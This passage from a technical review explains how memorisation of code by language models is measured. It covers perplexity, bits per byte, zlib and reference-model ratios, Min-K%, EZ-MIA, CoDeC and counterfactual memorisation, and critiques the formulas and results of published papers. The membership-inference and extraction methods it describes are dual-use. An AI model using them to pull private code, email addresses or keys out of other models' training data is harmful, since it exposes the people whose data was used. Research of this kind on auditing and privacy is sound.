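Both models give the snippet as a whole the same probability. Model B has the higher perplexity only because it splits the snippet into fewer tokens, which raises the average negative log-probability per token. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, notes that models with larger vocabularies tend to have higher perplexities.

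The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text instead. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion to *bits per byte*:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}\times\frac{\text{NLL}}{\ln 2}$$

Loss per character works the same way and gives the same result for plain English-alphabet code, where each character takes one byte. Either measure also solves the indentation problem above, since eight spaces count as eight bytes or eight characters however the tokeniser splits them.

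Bits per byte still depends somewhat on the tokeniser. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) considers untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A fair measure would score these models equally, since none has learned anything. But a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte and more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. Two published tokenisers with 200,000 tokens each differed by 0.88 bits per byte.

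Those gaps are for untrained models, so we can't infer from them how large the bias is after training. Bits per byte is much better than perplexity for comparing different models, but small differences may come from the tokeniser. Comparing snippets within one model, or at least one model family, is safer, and Ramos and colleagues do this with NLL.

### Perplexity by programming language

Even within one model, some programming languages are much easier to predict than others. Kotti and colleagues measured this with 18 open models, including versions of Llama, StarCoder 2, Qwen and Gemma, on 2,254 files from 881 GitHub projects, with 161 files in each of 14 languages. They chose projects with GNU licences because the first LLaMA model's GitHub data included only permissively licensed projects, and StarCoder 2's developers also excluded copyleft code. They couldn't confirm that the other models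 hadn't seen the files.

Ranking the languages by median perplexity within each model avoids comparing raw values between tokenisers. Shell scripts had the highest perplexity in all 18 models. Perl, R, Ruby and C also had high perplexity, and Python was in the middle, ninth in most models. Java was always among the three lowest, and Go and C# were usually close to it. Removing comments hardly changed the order. In a second collection of files, the nine shared languages had a similar order (rank correlation 0.75).

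Kotti and colleagues suggest that static types and fixed interfaces leave fewer plausible ways to continue the code. Another possible explanation is that models train on more Java than Shell. For LLaMA, they found no significant link between a language's share of the training projects and its perplexity, but a test on 14 languages could easily miss a moderate link.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained 420 models from scratch and estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. This loss was lower for C#, Java and Go than for JavaScript and Python. The mix of languages in the training data can't explain the difference, because each model was trained on a single language.

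A perplexity threshold set for one language can fail for another. Suppose that Java files not in a model's training data typically have a perplexity of 2, and Shell scripts not in it have a perplexity of 4. A threshold of 1.8 might work for Java, but it would miss a memorised Shell script with a perplexity of 2.5. A threshold of 3 for Shell would flag almost every Java file as seen in training. The same can happen within a language, for instance with generated configuration classes and hand-written numerical code.

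### Why an absolute value can't show memorisation

Choosing a threshold for each language would not fully solve the problem. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) argue that a perplexity value is "ill suited as a direct measure of memorization" because it depends heavily on the model and the data. Any decent model of English should assign lower perplexity to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data, because the first is more natural English. The kiln-shelf getter from earlier is similarly more predictable than unusual code.

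Carlini and colleagues compare the text with alternatives that would have been equally likely had the model never trained on it. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and compared the model's score for that number with its scores for other numbers in the same sentence. The inserted number had the lowest score, 14.63 bits. The next lowest was 18.56 bits, for a number that differed by one digit, which makes the inserted number about 15 times as probable. Since the digits were random, only the training data could have made that number more likely.

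Comparing perplexities can show whether a model has memorised some kinds of code. If a private file contains `SEED = 739104`, a tester can compare the perplexity of that line with that of copies containing other six-digit numbers. If the original line has much lower perplexity, the model has probably memorised the value, provided the value is arbitrary. The same result for `SECONDS = 86400` would not be evidence of memorisation, because the model could have learned the number of seconds in a day elsewhere.

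Most code has no such set of equally likely alternatives. Nobody can list all the ways a programmer might have written a sorting function and say how probable each one was before training, so testers have to use rougher comparisons. These include similar code published after the model's training, the snippet's score under a reference model, its compressed size, and the Min-K% score, which is computed from only the least likely tokens.

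## Adjusting perplexity for how predictable the code is

Several variants of perplexity are designed to correct for how easy a snippet is to predict. Some compare the snippet's score with another estimate of its predictability, while others use only the tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

Three of the oldest adjustments come from Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They searched text generated by GPT-2 for passages copied from its training data. Many low-perplexity samples were just repetitive, such as "I love you" over and over, or very common, such as the numbers from 1 to 100. They checked 100 unprompted samples from among those with the lowest perplexity, and only 9 contained memorised text.

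The invented line `return self.kiln_w` is short enough that most of the scores can be calculated by hand. The model assigned its five tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.1, which gives an NLL of 0.675 and a perplexity of 1.96.

### Lowercased perplexity

$$\text{lowercase score}=\frac{\text{perplexity of the snippet}}{\text{perplexity of the snippet in lowercase}}$$

If a model has memorised a passage, lowercasing the passage should make it much harder for the model to predict, because the capitals no longer match the memorised text. A low perplexity on the original relative to the lowercased version therefore suggests memorisation. The tester needs only one model, which scores both versions.

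Capitalisation affects meaning in code. In Python, `True` is a constant but `true` is an undefined name. In the Java line `Kiln kiln = new Kiln();`, only the capital distinguishes the class from the variable. Lowercasing such code makes it harder for any competent model to predict, whether or not the model memorised the original. Cao and colleagues measured StarCoder's perplexity on Python functions from 2023, after the model's training data ended. Mean perplexity rose by about a fifth, from 3.37 for the code as written to 4.06 in lowercase, even though the functions were almost certainly not in the training data.

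Other code has no capitals to remove. `return self.kiln_w` is already lowercase, so its score is exactly 1 even if the model has memorised the line. The score therefore depends heavily on naming style, and comparing Java with C would be close to meaningless.

### Perplexity against compressed length

$$\text{zlib score}=\frac{\text{NLL}}{\text{size of the snippet in bits after compression with zlib}}$$

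This score is meant to correct for repetition. zlib, a common compression library, replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy in the same input. A table of 200 nearly identical rows has low perplexity, but it also compresses to a very small size, so its score stays fairly high. Text scores low when the model predicts it well and zlib can't shorten it much. The tester needs only the model and a compressor.

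zlib starts each snippet from scratch, so it finds only repetition inside the snippet. It can't shorten `for i in range(n):` on the grounds that millions of other files contain the same line. Most of the predictability of code is of this second kind. A standard licence header has little internal repetition and a very low perplexity, so it gets about the lowest score possible. An ordinary loop that appears once in a snippet also gets no correction.

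Short snippets barely compress. The 18 characters of `return self.kiln_w` grow to 26 bytes (208 bits) under zlib, because nothing repeats and the format adds a header and a checksum. The snippet's score is 0.675/208, or 0.0032.

The score also depends on the file's length, because NLL is an average per token while compressed size is a total. A file twice as long with the same NLL gets roughly half the score. This did not affect Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, whose samples were all 256 tokens long. For snippets of different lengths, it is safer to divide the model's total loss in bits by the compressed size in bits. The example line has a total loss of 4.87 bits and a compressed size of 208 bits, so its score is 4.87/208 = 0.023.

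### The ratio to a reference model

$$\text{reference score}=\frac{\text{NLL under the model being tested}}{\text{NLL under the reference model}}$$

A second language model estimates how predictable code is in general much better than zlib does, because it has learned grammar, idioms and common libraries. If the tested model predicts a snippet far better than this reference model does, general predictability is less likely to explain the snippet's low perplexity.

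Suppose a reference model gives the five tokens of the example probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.001. Its NLL is 1.652 (perplexity 5.22), so the score is 0.675/1.652 = 0.41. The last token, `_w`, accounts for 94% of the difference in NLL between the models, because the tested model gives it a hundred times the probability that the reference model does.

Some researchers divide the perplexities instead of their logarithms. *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models* (2023) does this under the name "calibrated perplexity". In the example, this ratio is 1.96/5.22 = 0.38, or 2.66 if inverted. The two definitions can rank snippets differently. A snippet with an NLL of 0.1 under the tested model and 0.3 under the reference has a log ratio of 0.33 and a perplexity ratio of 0.82. A second snippet, with NLLs of 1.0 and 2.0, has a log ratio of 0.50 and a perplexity ratio of 0.37.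 The first looks more suspicious by the log ratio, and the second by the perplexity ratio. This choice matters more for code than for prose because NLLs are often very low for code.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues suggest two kinds of reference model. One is trained on different data, so it is unlikely to have memorised the same rare passages. The other is trained on the same data but is much smaller, so it has less capacity to memorise.

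The smaller model is usually easier to find, but using it as the reference can make the larger model's greater skill at predicting code look like memorisation. To predict `_w`, a model may need to use the constructor's assignment to `self.kiln_w` 200 lines earlier, and large models are better at this. The score would then be low for a snippet that neither model had seen. If people have copied a snippet very widely, both models may have memorised it, which brings the score close to 1 and hides the memorisation. A reference trained on other data avoids this, but most code models were trained on much the same GitHub files. If the two models use different tokenisers, the tester should compare loss per byte.

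### Min-K%

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a seen text contains fewer. They take the K per cent of tokens with the lowest probabilities and average the logarithms:

$$\text{Min-K\% score}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ln p(a_i\mid a_1\ldots a_{i-1})$$

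M is the set of selected tokens and |M| is their number. In the example, Min-20% covers only `_w`, and the score is ln 0.1 = −2.30. Min-40% adds `kiln`, and the score is −1.50. At 100% the score is −0.675, which is the NLL with its sign changed. A *high* score (closer to zero) suggests that the model was trained on the text.

The confounder here is the many easy tokens that dilute an average. Min-K% is popular because it needs no second model. Shi and colleagues tested it on 394 older Wikipedia articles and 394 created after the start of 2023. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data (a *member*) scores as more likely seen than a random text from outside it (a *non-member*). Guessing gives 0.5. Min-20% had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models, against 0.67 for plain perplexity and 0.61 for the lowercase score. They chose K = 20 after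 trying five values on Wikipedia text, so there is no particular reason to think it is best for code.

A Min-K% score for code largely measures how unusual its names and strings are. Dropping the easy tokens removes many brackets and colons and leaves mostly names and string constants, because the grammar decides the punctuation but a programmer can call a variable anything. In the example, the two least likely tokens are the two halves of the name `kiln_w`. A new function can therefore score as seen if it uses only `data`, `result` and `i`, and a function from the training data can score as unseen if it is full of in-house abbreviations.

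Arbitrary constants are a bigger problem for the Min-20% score. Suppose a 100-token snippet contains a 20-token hash. If the model memorised everything except the hash, those 20 tokens could make up the entire Min-20% set, and the score would reflect none of the memorised code. The tester should also exclude the opening tokens before selecting the 20% with the lowest probability.

Names and constants are the hardest parts of a snippet for a model to guess. A high Min-K% score on a snippet with unusual names is therefore fairly good evidence of memorisation, and much better evidence than a high score on a snippet with ordinary names.

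### Min-K%++

A probability of 0.1 means one thing when the model strongly expected another token and something else when it had no clear favourite. Min-K%++ adjusts for this. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) gives the score for a single token as

$$z_i=\frac{\ln p(a_i\mid a_1\ldots a_{i-1})-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here μ is the average log-probability over the vocabulary at that position, weighted by the model's own probabilities, and σ is the standard deviation. The method then averages the lowest K per cent of these values, and a high result again suggests that the text was in the training data.

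If the model assigns `_w` a probability of 0.1, the token's adjusted score depends on how the other 0.9 is distributed. If it all goes to `_id`, the log-probability has mean μ = −0.325 and standard deviation σ = 0.659, and `_w` scores −3. If it is spread evenly over 18 other suffixes, `_w` is the most likely token and scores +3. Plain Min-20% gives −2.30 in both cases.

The adjustment needs the model's probabilities for the full vocabulary at each position, so it doesn't work with an interface that returns only the probability of the supplied token. It also reacts strongly to unexpected tokens where the model is nearly certain, as it often is in code. If the model gives a semicolon a probability of 0.99 and a comma 0.01, and the snippet has the comma, that one token scores about −10. A single stylistic quirk can dominate the score of a short snippet.

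Min-K%++ doesn't clearly improve on plain Min-K% for code. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), it had a lower AUC on GitHub code at all five model sizes, though the difference was under three points for the larger models. A newer variant, *Gap-K%* (2026), uses the gap between the actual token and the model's top prediction.

### EZ-MIA and the tokens a model gets wrong

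*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) covers a narrower case. Its method, EZ-MIA, tests whether a snippet was in the data used for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The reference model is the base model before fine-tuning, so the two models differ only in the fine-tuning.

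The method has four steps:

1. Find the error positions, where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is not the token that actually comes next.
2. At each one, subtract the base model's log-probability for the actual token from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Add up the increases to get P, and the sizes of the decreases to get N.
4. Divide P by N. A high ratio suggests that the snippet was in the fine-tuning data.

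Ilić and colleagues look at errors because training has little effect on tokens the model already predicts well. Each training step pushes up the probability of the correct token, and the push is proportional to one minus the current probability. On Python code, fine-tuning improved the rank of the correct token at 49.5% of error positions for members and 40.4% for non-members. At positions the model got right, the figures were 7.7% and 6.3%.

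For a 3-billion-parameter code model, EZ-MIA had an AUC of 0.893 on Python and found 38.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. The model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves fewer traces of the training data. On news text, EZ-MIA found 82.6% of members after full fine-tuning of GPT-2 and 1.5% after LoRA.

These results don't hold for the large corpora used in the original training, where Ilić and colleagues say the signal is far weaker. The tester also needs the base model, which is rarely available for a commercial product.

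The ratio is also unreliable for short snippets. Suppose the reference in the five-token example is the base model, and `_w` is the only token that the fine-tuned model gets wrong. Its log-probability rose by ln 100 = 4.61, so P = 4.61 and N = 0, and the ratio is infinite. Ilić and colleagues recommend classifying such a snippet as a member. None of their 2,000 test sequences had N = 0, but those sequences averaged more than 350 tokens, whereas a single token can decide the classification of a one-line snippet. They also recommend treating a snippet with no errors as a member. This is a bad rule for code, because a good model can predict every token of a routine getter it has never seen. P/(P + N) gives the same ranking and avoids division by zero when there is at least one change to count, but a short snippet's score can still depend on one token.

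Fine-tuning on a company's repository could also cause false alarms. The model will learn the company's names and coding habits, which should raise the probabilities it assigns to code in files from the same repository that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### CoDeC and in-context examples

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoDeC, which scores a whole dataset, such as a benchmark, rather than a single snippet as the scores above do. The tester computes the model's average log-probability for each item, first alone and then with another item from the same dataset in front of it. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items whose average log-probability falls when the other item is added.

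For an unseen dataset, the example usually helps by showing the model the format and style. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the example tends to interfere with what it memorised. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some very varied ones reached 60%, so they advise comparing several models on the same data. About 100 items are enough for a stable result.

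CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets almost perfectly (AUC 99.9%), but a high score doesn't show that any particular item was in the training data. A model fine-tuned on part of a question set also had high CoDeC scores on the questions it had not seen from the same set.

### Signs and definitions that differ between papers

Some of these scores are low for seen code and some are high. The table uses the definitions given above.

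| Score | Value for `return self.kiln_w` | Suggests the model saw the code |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 1.96 | Low |
| Lowercase score | 1 | Low |
| zlib score | 0.0032 | Low |
| Reference score (log ratio) | 0.41 | Low |
| Min-20% | −2.30 | High |
| Min-40% | −1.50 | High |
| Min-20%++ | Depends on the other tokens' probabilities | High |
| EZ-MIA | Infinite | High |

Published papers don't always follow these conventions, and some are inconsistent about their own. Cao and colleagues use Shi and colleagues' formula for Min-K%, under which a higher score suggests that the model saw the code in training. But they contradict this by writing that a lower value means the code is closer to the training data for all six of their scores, including three versions of Min-K%. They report that all six scores dropped together on the code from 2023, so they probably plotted Min-K% with its sign reversed.

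The algorithm published by Maity, Belbachir and colleagues (2026) in *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* has a similar problem with more serious consequences. It averages the lowest log-probabilities and labels a snippet "Non-Member" if the result is above the threshold. Implemented as printed, it would flag unfamiliar code and clear familiar code. They correctly explain elsewhere that training data gets higher probabilities. Their rule for setting the threshold makes sense only if members score lower, so their program may well average the negative log-probability. They also describe K as a number of tokens and settle on 10, which is half of a 20-token snippet but 1% of a 1,000-token file.

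The sign of the score can also be inconsistent within a single list of formulas. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, count a text as a member when its score is above a threshold. Of the five formulas they then list, only Min-K%++ fits this rule. The other four, including loss and Min-K%, give lower scores for members. For the reference model formula, they subtract the reference model's loss from the tested model's, while Ilić and colleagues do the reverse. A wrong sign turns an AUC of 0.7 into 0.3, so a result well below 0.5 is worth checking for this mistake.

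Papers define the zlib score in subtly different ways. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues divide the *logarithm* of perplexity by the compressed size, but Cao and colleagues divide perplexity itself. This can change which snippet looks more memorised. If one snippet has an NLL of 0.1 and compresses to 1,000 bits, and another has an NLL of 0.5 and compresses to 2,000, the first has the lower (more memorised) score with the logarithm, but the second does with perplexity. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so when it is the numerator, it hardly varies among very predictable snippets and the score mostly reflects their length.

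Cao and colleagues' lowercase measure is the perplexity of the lowercased code alone, not its ratio to the perplexity of the original, so it can't show how much the capitals affected perplexity.

A quick way to check the sign is to score the MIT licence, which many models have memorised, and a few lines of newly written code full of random names. If the licence isn't rated more likely to have been seen in training than the new code, the formula or the program contains an error.

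### An early test on code models

Yang, Zhao and colleagues adapted several of these scores to code in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models* (2023). They chose two versions of CodeParrot, a Python model, with 1.5 billion and 110 million parameters, because the training data was public and, at about 50 GB, small enough to search.

They generated 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens with each of four methods. The first prompted the model with only the start-of-text token. The second used the same prompt but sampled the first 20 tokens much more randomly. The third prompted it with function headers from files held out of training, similar to what a programmer might give a completion tool. The fourth prompted it with the most common memorised passage from the first method's outputs.

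Yang and colleagues then used a clone detector called Simian to compare the outputs with the training data. They counted a passage as memorised if at least six lines matched exactly, including comments and spacing. A model could produce six conventional lines without having seen them, so some of these passages may not be memorised in the stricter sense.

The first method produced 40,125 distinct memorised passages. On average, about 57% of the larger model's outputs and 43% of the smaller one's contained at least one. Yang and colleagues sorted a random sample of 381 passages by hand, allowing more than one category for each. Licence and copyright notices appeared in 216 and import statements in 129, as expected, since the outputs start where files start. With function headers as prompts, 304 of 381 passages contained program code, compared with 239 for the first method. The first method's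 outputs also included 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that matched the training data exactly.

Passages that occurred more often in the training data also occurred more often in the outputs (rank correlation 0.80). Longer outputs also revealed more. Raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the larger model's count from 26,420 to 61,787.

Yang and colleagues then ranked the outputs by four scores, without using the training data, and checked how many of the top 100 contained a memorised passage:

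| Ranking | CodeParrot, 256 tokens | CodeParrot, 512 tokens | Small version, 256 tokens | Small version, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Log ratio of the large model to the small one | 100% | 79% | 97% | 98% |
| zlib score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average perplexity of six-line windows | 74% | 24% | 86% | 36% |

Their introduction puts the first three rankings at over 97%, which overlooks the 92% and the 79%.

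The high figures are less impressive than they look, because random picks would have been right about half the time. For the small model's 256-token outputs, the memorised passages in the top 100 by perplexity and by zlib score were all licence text, which anyone could have found without a score. The ratio of the two models did better, as 12% of its memorised passages contained program code. This fits the reasoning behind the ratio, since both models predict licence text well. The figures also cover only the top 100 of 20,000 outputs, and leave out the thousands of memorised passages further down the list.

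The window score probably failed because of how it was defined. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues took the *lowest* perplexity of any 50-token window, so that one memorised passage would stand out from unfamiliar text around it. Yang and colleagues instead averaged the windows' perplexities, and one badly predicted window can dominate the average.

They also applied the ratio to two larger models then in use, InCoder and StarCoder, and searched GitHub for the 100 top-ranked outputs of each. They found matching code for 81% of InCoder's outputs and 75% of StarCoder's, though a match doesn't confirm that the code was in the training data.

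These results are all for text that the models generated. Testers usually start with a snippet that a person wrote, and the later results for such code are much weaker. Cao and colleagues found that their six scores hardly differed between Python functions from before and after StarCoder's training cutoff, and the newest functions looked the most familiar. Maity and colleagues used Min-K% to compare Python code from Stack Overflow with artificially altered versions, and got AUCs between 0.54 and 0.71 across nine models. The GitHub test in the free-energy paper gave higher AUCs for Min-K%, from 0.74 to 0.83. How far such figures reflect memorisation depends on how the researchers chose the unseen code.

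## Separating memorised code from code that is easy to guess

The scores in the last section are all meant to account for how well a model would predict a snippet if it had never trained on it. Testers can measure this directly by retraining the model without the snippet, but most have to approximate it.

### Training with and without the snippet

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the *counterfactual memorisation* of a training document x as the difference between two averages:

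$$\text{mem}(x)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\,[M(A(S),x)]}_{\text{trained with }x}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'),x)]}_{\text{trained without }x}$$

S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, and A is the training procedure. M measures how well the resulting model does on x, here as the share of tokens that the model ranks first, given the real text before each one. If models trained with a function get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 85%, the function's score is only 0.05, because models can guess most of it without having trained on it.

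One set of models can score every document in a collection this way. For each of three text collections, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents, so any one document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. A press release printed entirely in capitals scored 0.65, while two stock-option reports written from a template scored 0.04. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them couldn't learn them.

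These collections were news, web pages and Wikipedia articles, and the models trained on them 60 times. We can therefore infer little from the sizes of the scores about a large code model that trains on most files only a few times.

A low score can mean that the text is easy to guess or that the collection holds other copies of it. If there are ten other copies, the chance that a random quarter of the data contains none of them is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Nearly all the models trained "without" the document would have trained on a copy of it. Even if a model could recite the MIT licence perfectly, any one file containing the licence would still score close to zero. To learn whether the model memorised the licence, a tester would have to remove every copy. In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiment, the retrained model still produced many of the completions until the team deleted partial matches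 as well.

Near-copies cause the same problem. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses the term *cross-influence* for the effect of training on one example on the predictions for another. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with strings generated from artificial grammars. Training on a string noticeably lowered the model's loss on strings with a similar structure, but had little effect on very different ones and sometimes made them harder to predict. A renamed copy of a function is probably similar enough to make the comparison unreliable.

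### Stand-ins for the missing model

Two models can replace the 400 models if the trainer assigns each snippet at random to one of them and trains both in the same way. *TRAP* (2026) shows that the difference between the two models on a snippet is an unbiased but noisy estimate of counterfactual memorisation, so it is more useful for estimating the average over a thousand snippets than for judging a single one.

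Most testers have to work with models that somebody else trained. If the developer released the order of the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), a tester can compare a checkpoint from just before the model reached the snippet with a later one. But the later checkpoint is also better at code in general, which could explain some of its improvement on the snippet. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) treats this as a problem of cause and effect, because we can observe how the later checkpoint does on the snippet but not how it would have done without training on it.

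Similar code that the model never saw can help separate the effect of training on a snippet from general improvement. Suppose the snippet's NLL falls from 1.20 to 0.70 between the two checkpoints, while the NLL of the similar code falls from 1.20 to 1.00. General improvement then accounts for 0.20 of the snippet's drop, which leaves 0.30 as the estimated effect of training on it. This assumes that the snippet would otherwise have improved by as much as the similar code.

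Another stand-in is a sibling model, ideally one with the same design but different training data. If any stand-in, whether a sibling or the earlier checkpoint, has already been trained on a near-copy of the snippet, it will predict the snippet well too, and a memorised snippet will look easy to guess. If the model was trained on the near-copy between the two checkpoints, the tester will wrongly attribute the resulting improvement to the snippet itself.

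### How well a string can be predicted from context

Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter measure, *contextual memorisation*. It asks how well a model could predict a string from its context alone, by which they mean the preceding text together with everything the model can learn about the language from other examples. They train one model with the string and one without it, and compute

$$\text{contextual memorisation}=\frac{L_{\text{best without}}-L_{\text{with}}}{L_{\text{best without}}}$$

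L is the loss on the string, measured as NLL. The loss of the model trained without the string usually falls as the model learns the language, then rises as it overfits to its training examples. The formula uses the lowest loss this model reaches. Counterfactual memorisation, as Ghosh and colleagues compute it, instead uses the model's loss at the same point in training.

Suppose a model trained without the string reaches its lowest loss on it, 0.8, after six passes through the data, and that loss rises back to 1.0 after ten. A model trained with the string has a loss of 0.4 on it after ten passes. The counterfactual score is (1.0 − 0.4)/1.0 = 0.6, and the contextual score is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.8 = 0.5. The contextual score can never be higher than the counterfactual score.

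Their experiments also show that a fixed cut-off can fail badly. They compared two artificial languages, one much more predictable than the other, at the point where the model had learned each best. A loss threshold of 0.2 flagged nearly all the training strings in the predictable language as memorised and none in the unpredictable one. By the contextual measure, the model had memorised nearly all the strings in the unpredictable language and a smaller share in the predictable one.

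Ghosh and colleagues then re-examined 10,000 strings that other researchers had listed as memorised by Pythia-1B, a model trained on the Pile. Retraining Pythia for each string was impractical, so they used OLMo-1B, a model of similar size trained on a different corpus, Dolma. If OLMo reproduced a string at least as accurately as Pythia did, they counted the string as predictable from context.

OLMo matched or beat Pythia on 38.5% of the strings. The reclassified examples include a Mozilla licence header, a list of consecutive dates in July 2014, repeated LaTeX markup, and the parameters `int t30, int t31, int t32`. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that most of the strings are predictable, but their own rule doesn't support this. They also report that OLMo reproduced 52.4% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, but Pythia was more accurate on some of those.

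The dates and the parameters are easy to guess, but the exact wording of the licence is not. A clearer example of memorisation in the list is a line of HTML that loads a JavaScript library and includes a long cryptographic hash. Both models reproduced the line perfectly. Nobody can guess a hash from knowing HTML, so both models must have memorised it from the many web pages that contain that line.

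OLMo is therefore a weak control for widely copied code. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) lists the sources of each model's training data, and both models trained on public code. Ghosh and colleagues call OLMo's accuracy an upper bound on how well a string can be predicted from context. Low accuracy is therefore evidence that a string is hard to guess, but high accuracy doesn't show that it is easy. The 38.5% is best read as the share of strings for which this control can't establish memorisation.

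### Copies and templates

Counting copies and checking for patterns would have separated the hash from the dates. Prashanth and colleagues do both when they sort completed sequences into recitation (at least six copies), reconstruction (a repeating or counting template) and recollection (everything else). For the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, their counts are:

| Category | Sequences | Share of total | Growth from the 70-million-parameter model |
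|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | 1,566,369 | 83.7% | 4.3 times |
| Reconstruction | 55,114 | 2.9% | 1.8 times |
| Recollection | 249,733 | 13.3% | 13.5 times |

Reconstruction grew least, which suggests that even a very small model can continue a simple pattern. Recollection grew fastest, so larger models retain more text that is rare in the corpus. The shares here are calculated from the counts, because the published percentages for this model (84.6%, 4.1% and 11.3%) don't match them. In the counts, the share of reconstruction falls slightly late in training. The published percentages show a jump over that period because of the same error, and Prashanth and colleagues tentatively attribute the jump to the model learning more complex templates.

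They set the limit at six copies because the difference in perplexity between memorised and unmemorised sequences was greatest there. Memorised sequences had lower perplexity, but the difference almost vanished for very heavily copied sequences, so perplexity no longer indicated which ones the model could reproduce. Each extra copy also made memorisation more likely below that limit, but further copies made little difference once a sequence had more than five.

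The recited code was mostly boilerplate from web development. One fragment of Java documentation, a list of the methods that every object inherits, occurred 18,963 times. The recollected code includes templates that the check missed, such as a series of C++ functions called `mode_custom_5`, `mode_custom_6` and so on, which differ only in the number.

Code was more likely than prose to be memorised in all three categories and at every model size. Prashanth and colleagues infer that something about code itself, beyond duplication and obvious patterns, makes it easier to memorise. That may be right, but undetected templates like the numbered functions could explain part of the difference.

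They found that, outside the template category, the model was more likely to have memorised a sequence if the first half was hard to predict and the second half easy. An unusual opening may precede only one continuation in the whole corpus, so it can be enough to retrieve that continuation. A tester can check a single snippet for this pattern by computing perplexity separately for each half. Low perplexity in both halves is more typical of a template.

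### Which kinds of code models memorise

Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, compared types of snippet with better controls. They fine-tuned six code models on Python files from 25 GitHub repositories created after the models' release, then took 3,000 passages of 100 tokens from those files. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage and sampled five continuations. They counted a passage as memorised if any continuation matched the real one exactly or scored above 0.85 on CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two pieces of code are in wording, syntax and data flow.

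They then dropped every passage that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning, which removed much of the code that is easy to guess. The original model serves here as the earlier checkpoint.

Licences had by far the highest memorisation rate, though they made up only 0.7% of the passages, or about 21. Within program code, import statements had the highest rate. Both results agree with what Yang and colleagues found in CodeParrot's output. Passages were also more likely to be memorised if they occurred often in the training files or compressed well.

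The result for control flow, meaning loops and conditions, is less clear. Catal and colleagues describe it as the second most memorised type of code, at 25.2%, and warn that business logic could leak. But 25.2% is also the share of control flow among their code passages, so it probably isn't a memorisation rate. Most of the matches were approximate, and a model fine-tuned on a repository learns its names and coding habits, so it could produce a similar loop without having memorised that one. Since all 3,000 passages came from the training files, the experiment doesn't show how often the model would have matched held-out files from the same repositories.

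Catal and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any single example. Under the mildest setting, memorisation of import statements fell by about 100% and of licences by about 70%, but of control flow by only about 20%. Patterns learned from many different examples should survive this noise better than memorised passages. This suggests that many of the control-flow matches came from generalisation, though they don't draw that conclusion.

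Results also differ widely between programming languages. Chen and colleagues tested whether models could complete 32 tokens from the preceding 32, using 300,000 sequences from each language in the training data. For StarCoder's 7-billion-parameter version, their counts work out at 24.8% of sequences for Scala, 23.0% for Java, 17.8% for C, 7.0% for Python, 3.5% for Ruby and 0.3% for R. They did not control for guessable code, and Java's high rate partly reflects how predictable it is. But predictability can't explain the whole ranking, because C had high perplexity in Kotti and colleagues' comparison and still ranks third among StarCoder's 21 languages. C's rank might be due to heavily copied files, which could be tested by counting copies.

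### Why perplexity can rise while the code is still retained

Perplexity and retention can also diverge during training. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) took a partly trained model, trained it once on a batch of held-out text, then resumed normal training without that batch. They periodically measured the share of tokens in the batch that the model still ranked first.

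This share fell quickly and then levelled off at a value called the *forgetting baseline*. In many of the runs, perplexity on the batch nevertheless kept rising.

The two measures can give different results because the first depends only on which token ranks highest, while perplexity depends on the probability of the correct token. Suppose the model gives every correct token in a snippet a probability of 0.9, and after further training gives each one 0.4, with no alternative above 0.3. Perplexity rises from 1.11 to 2.50, but the correct token still ranks first every time, so the model would still reproduce the whole snippet if it always picked the most likely token. A tester who looked only at perplexity might conclude that the model no longer had the snippet memorised.

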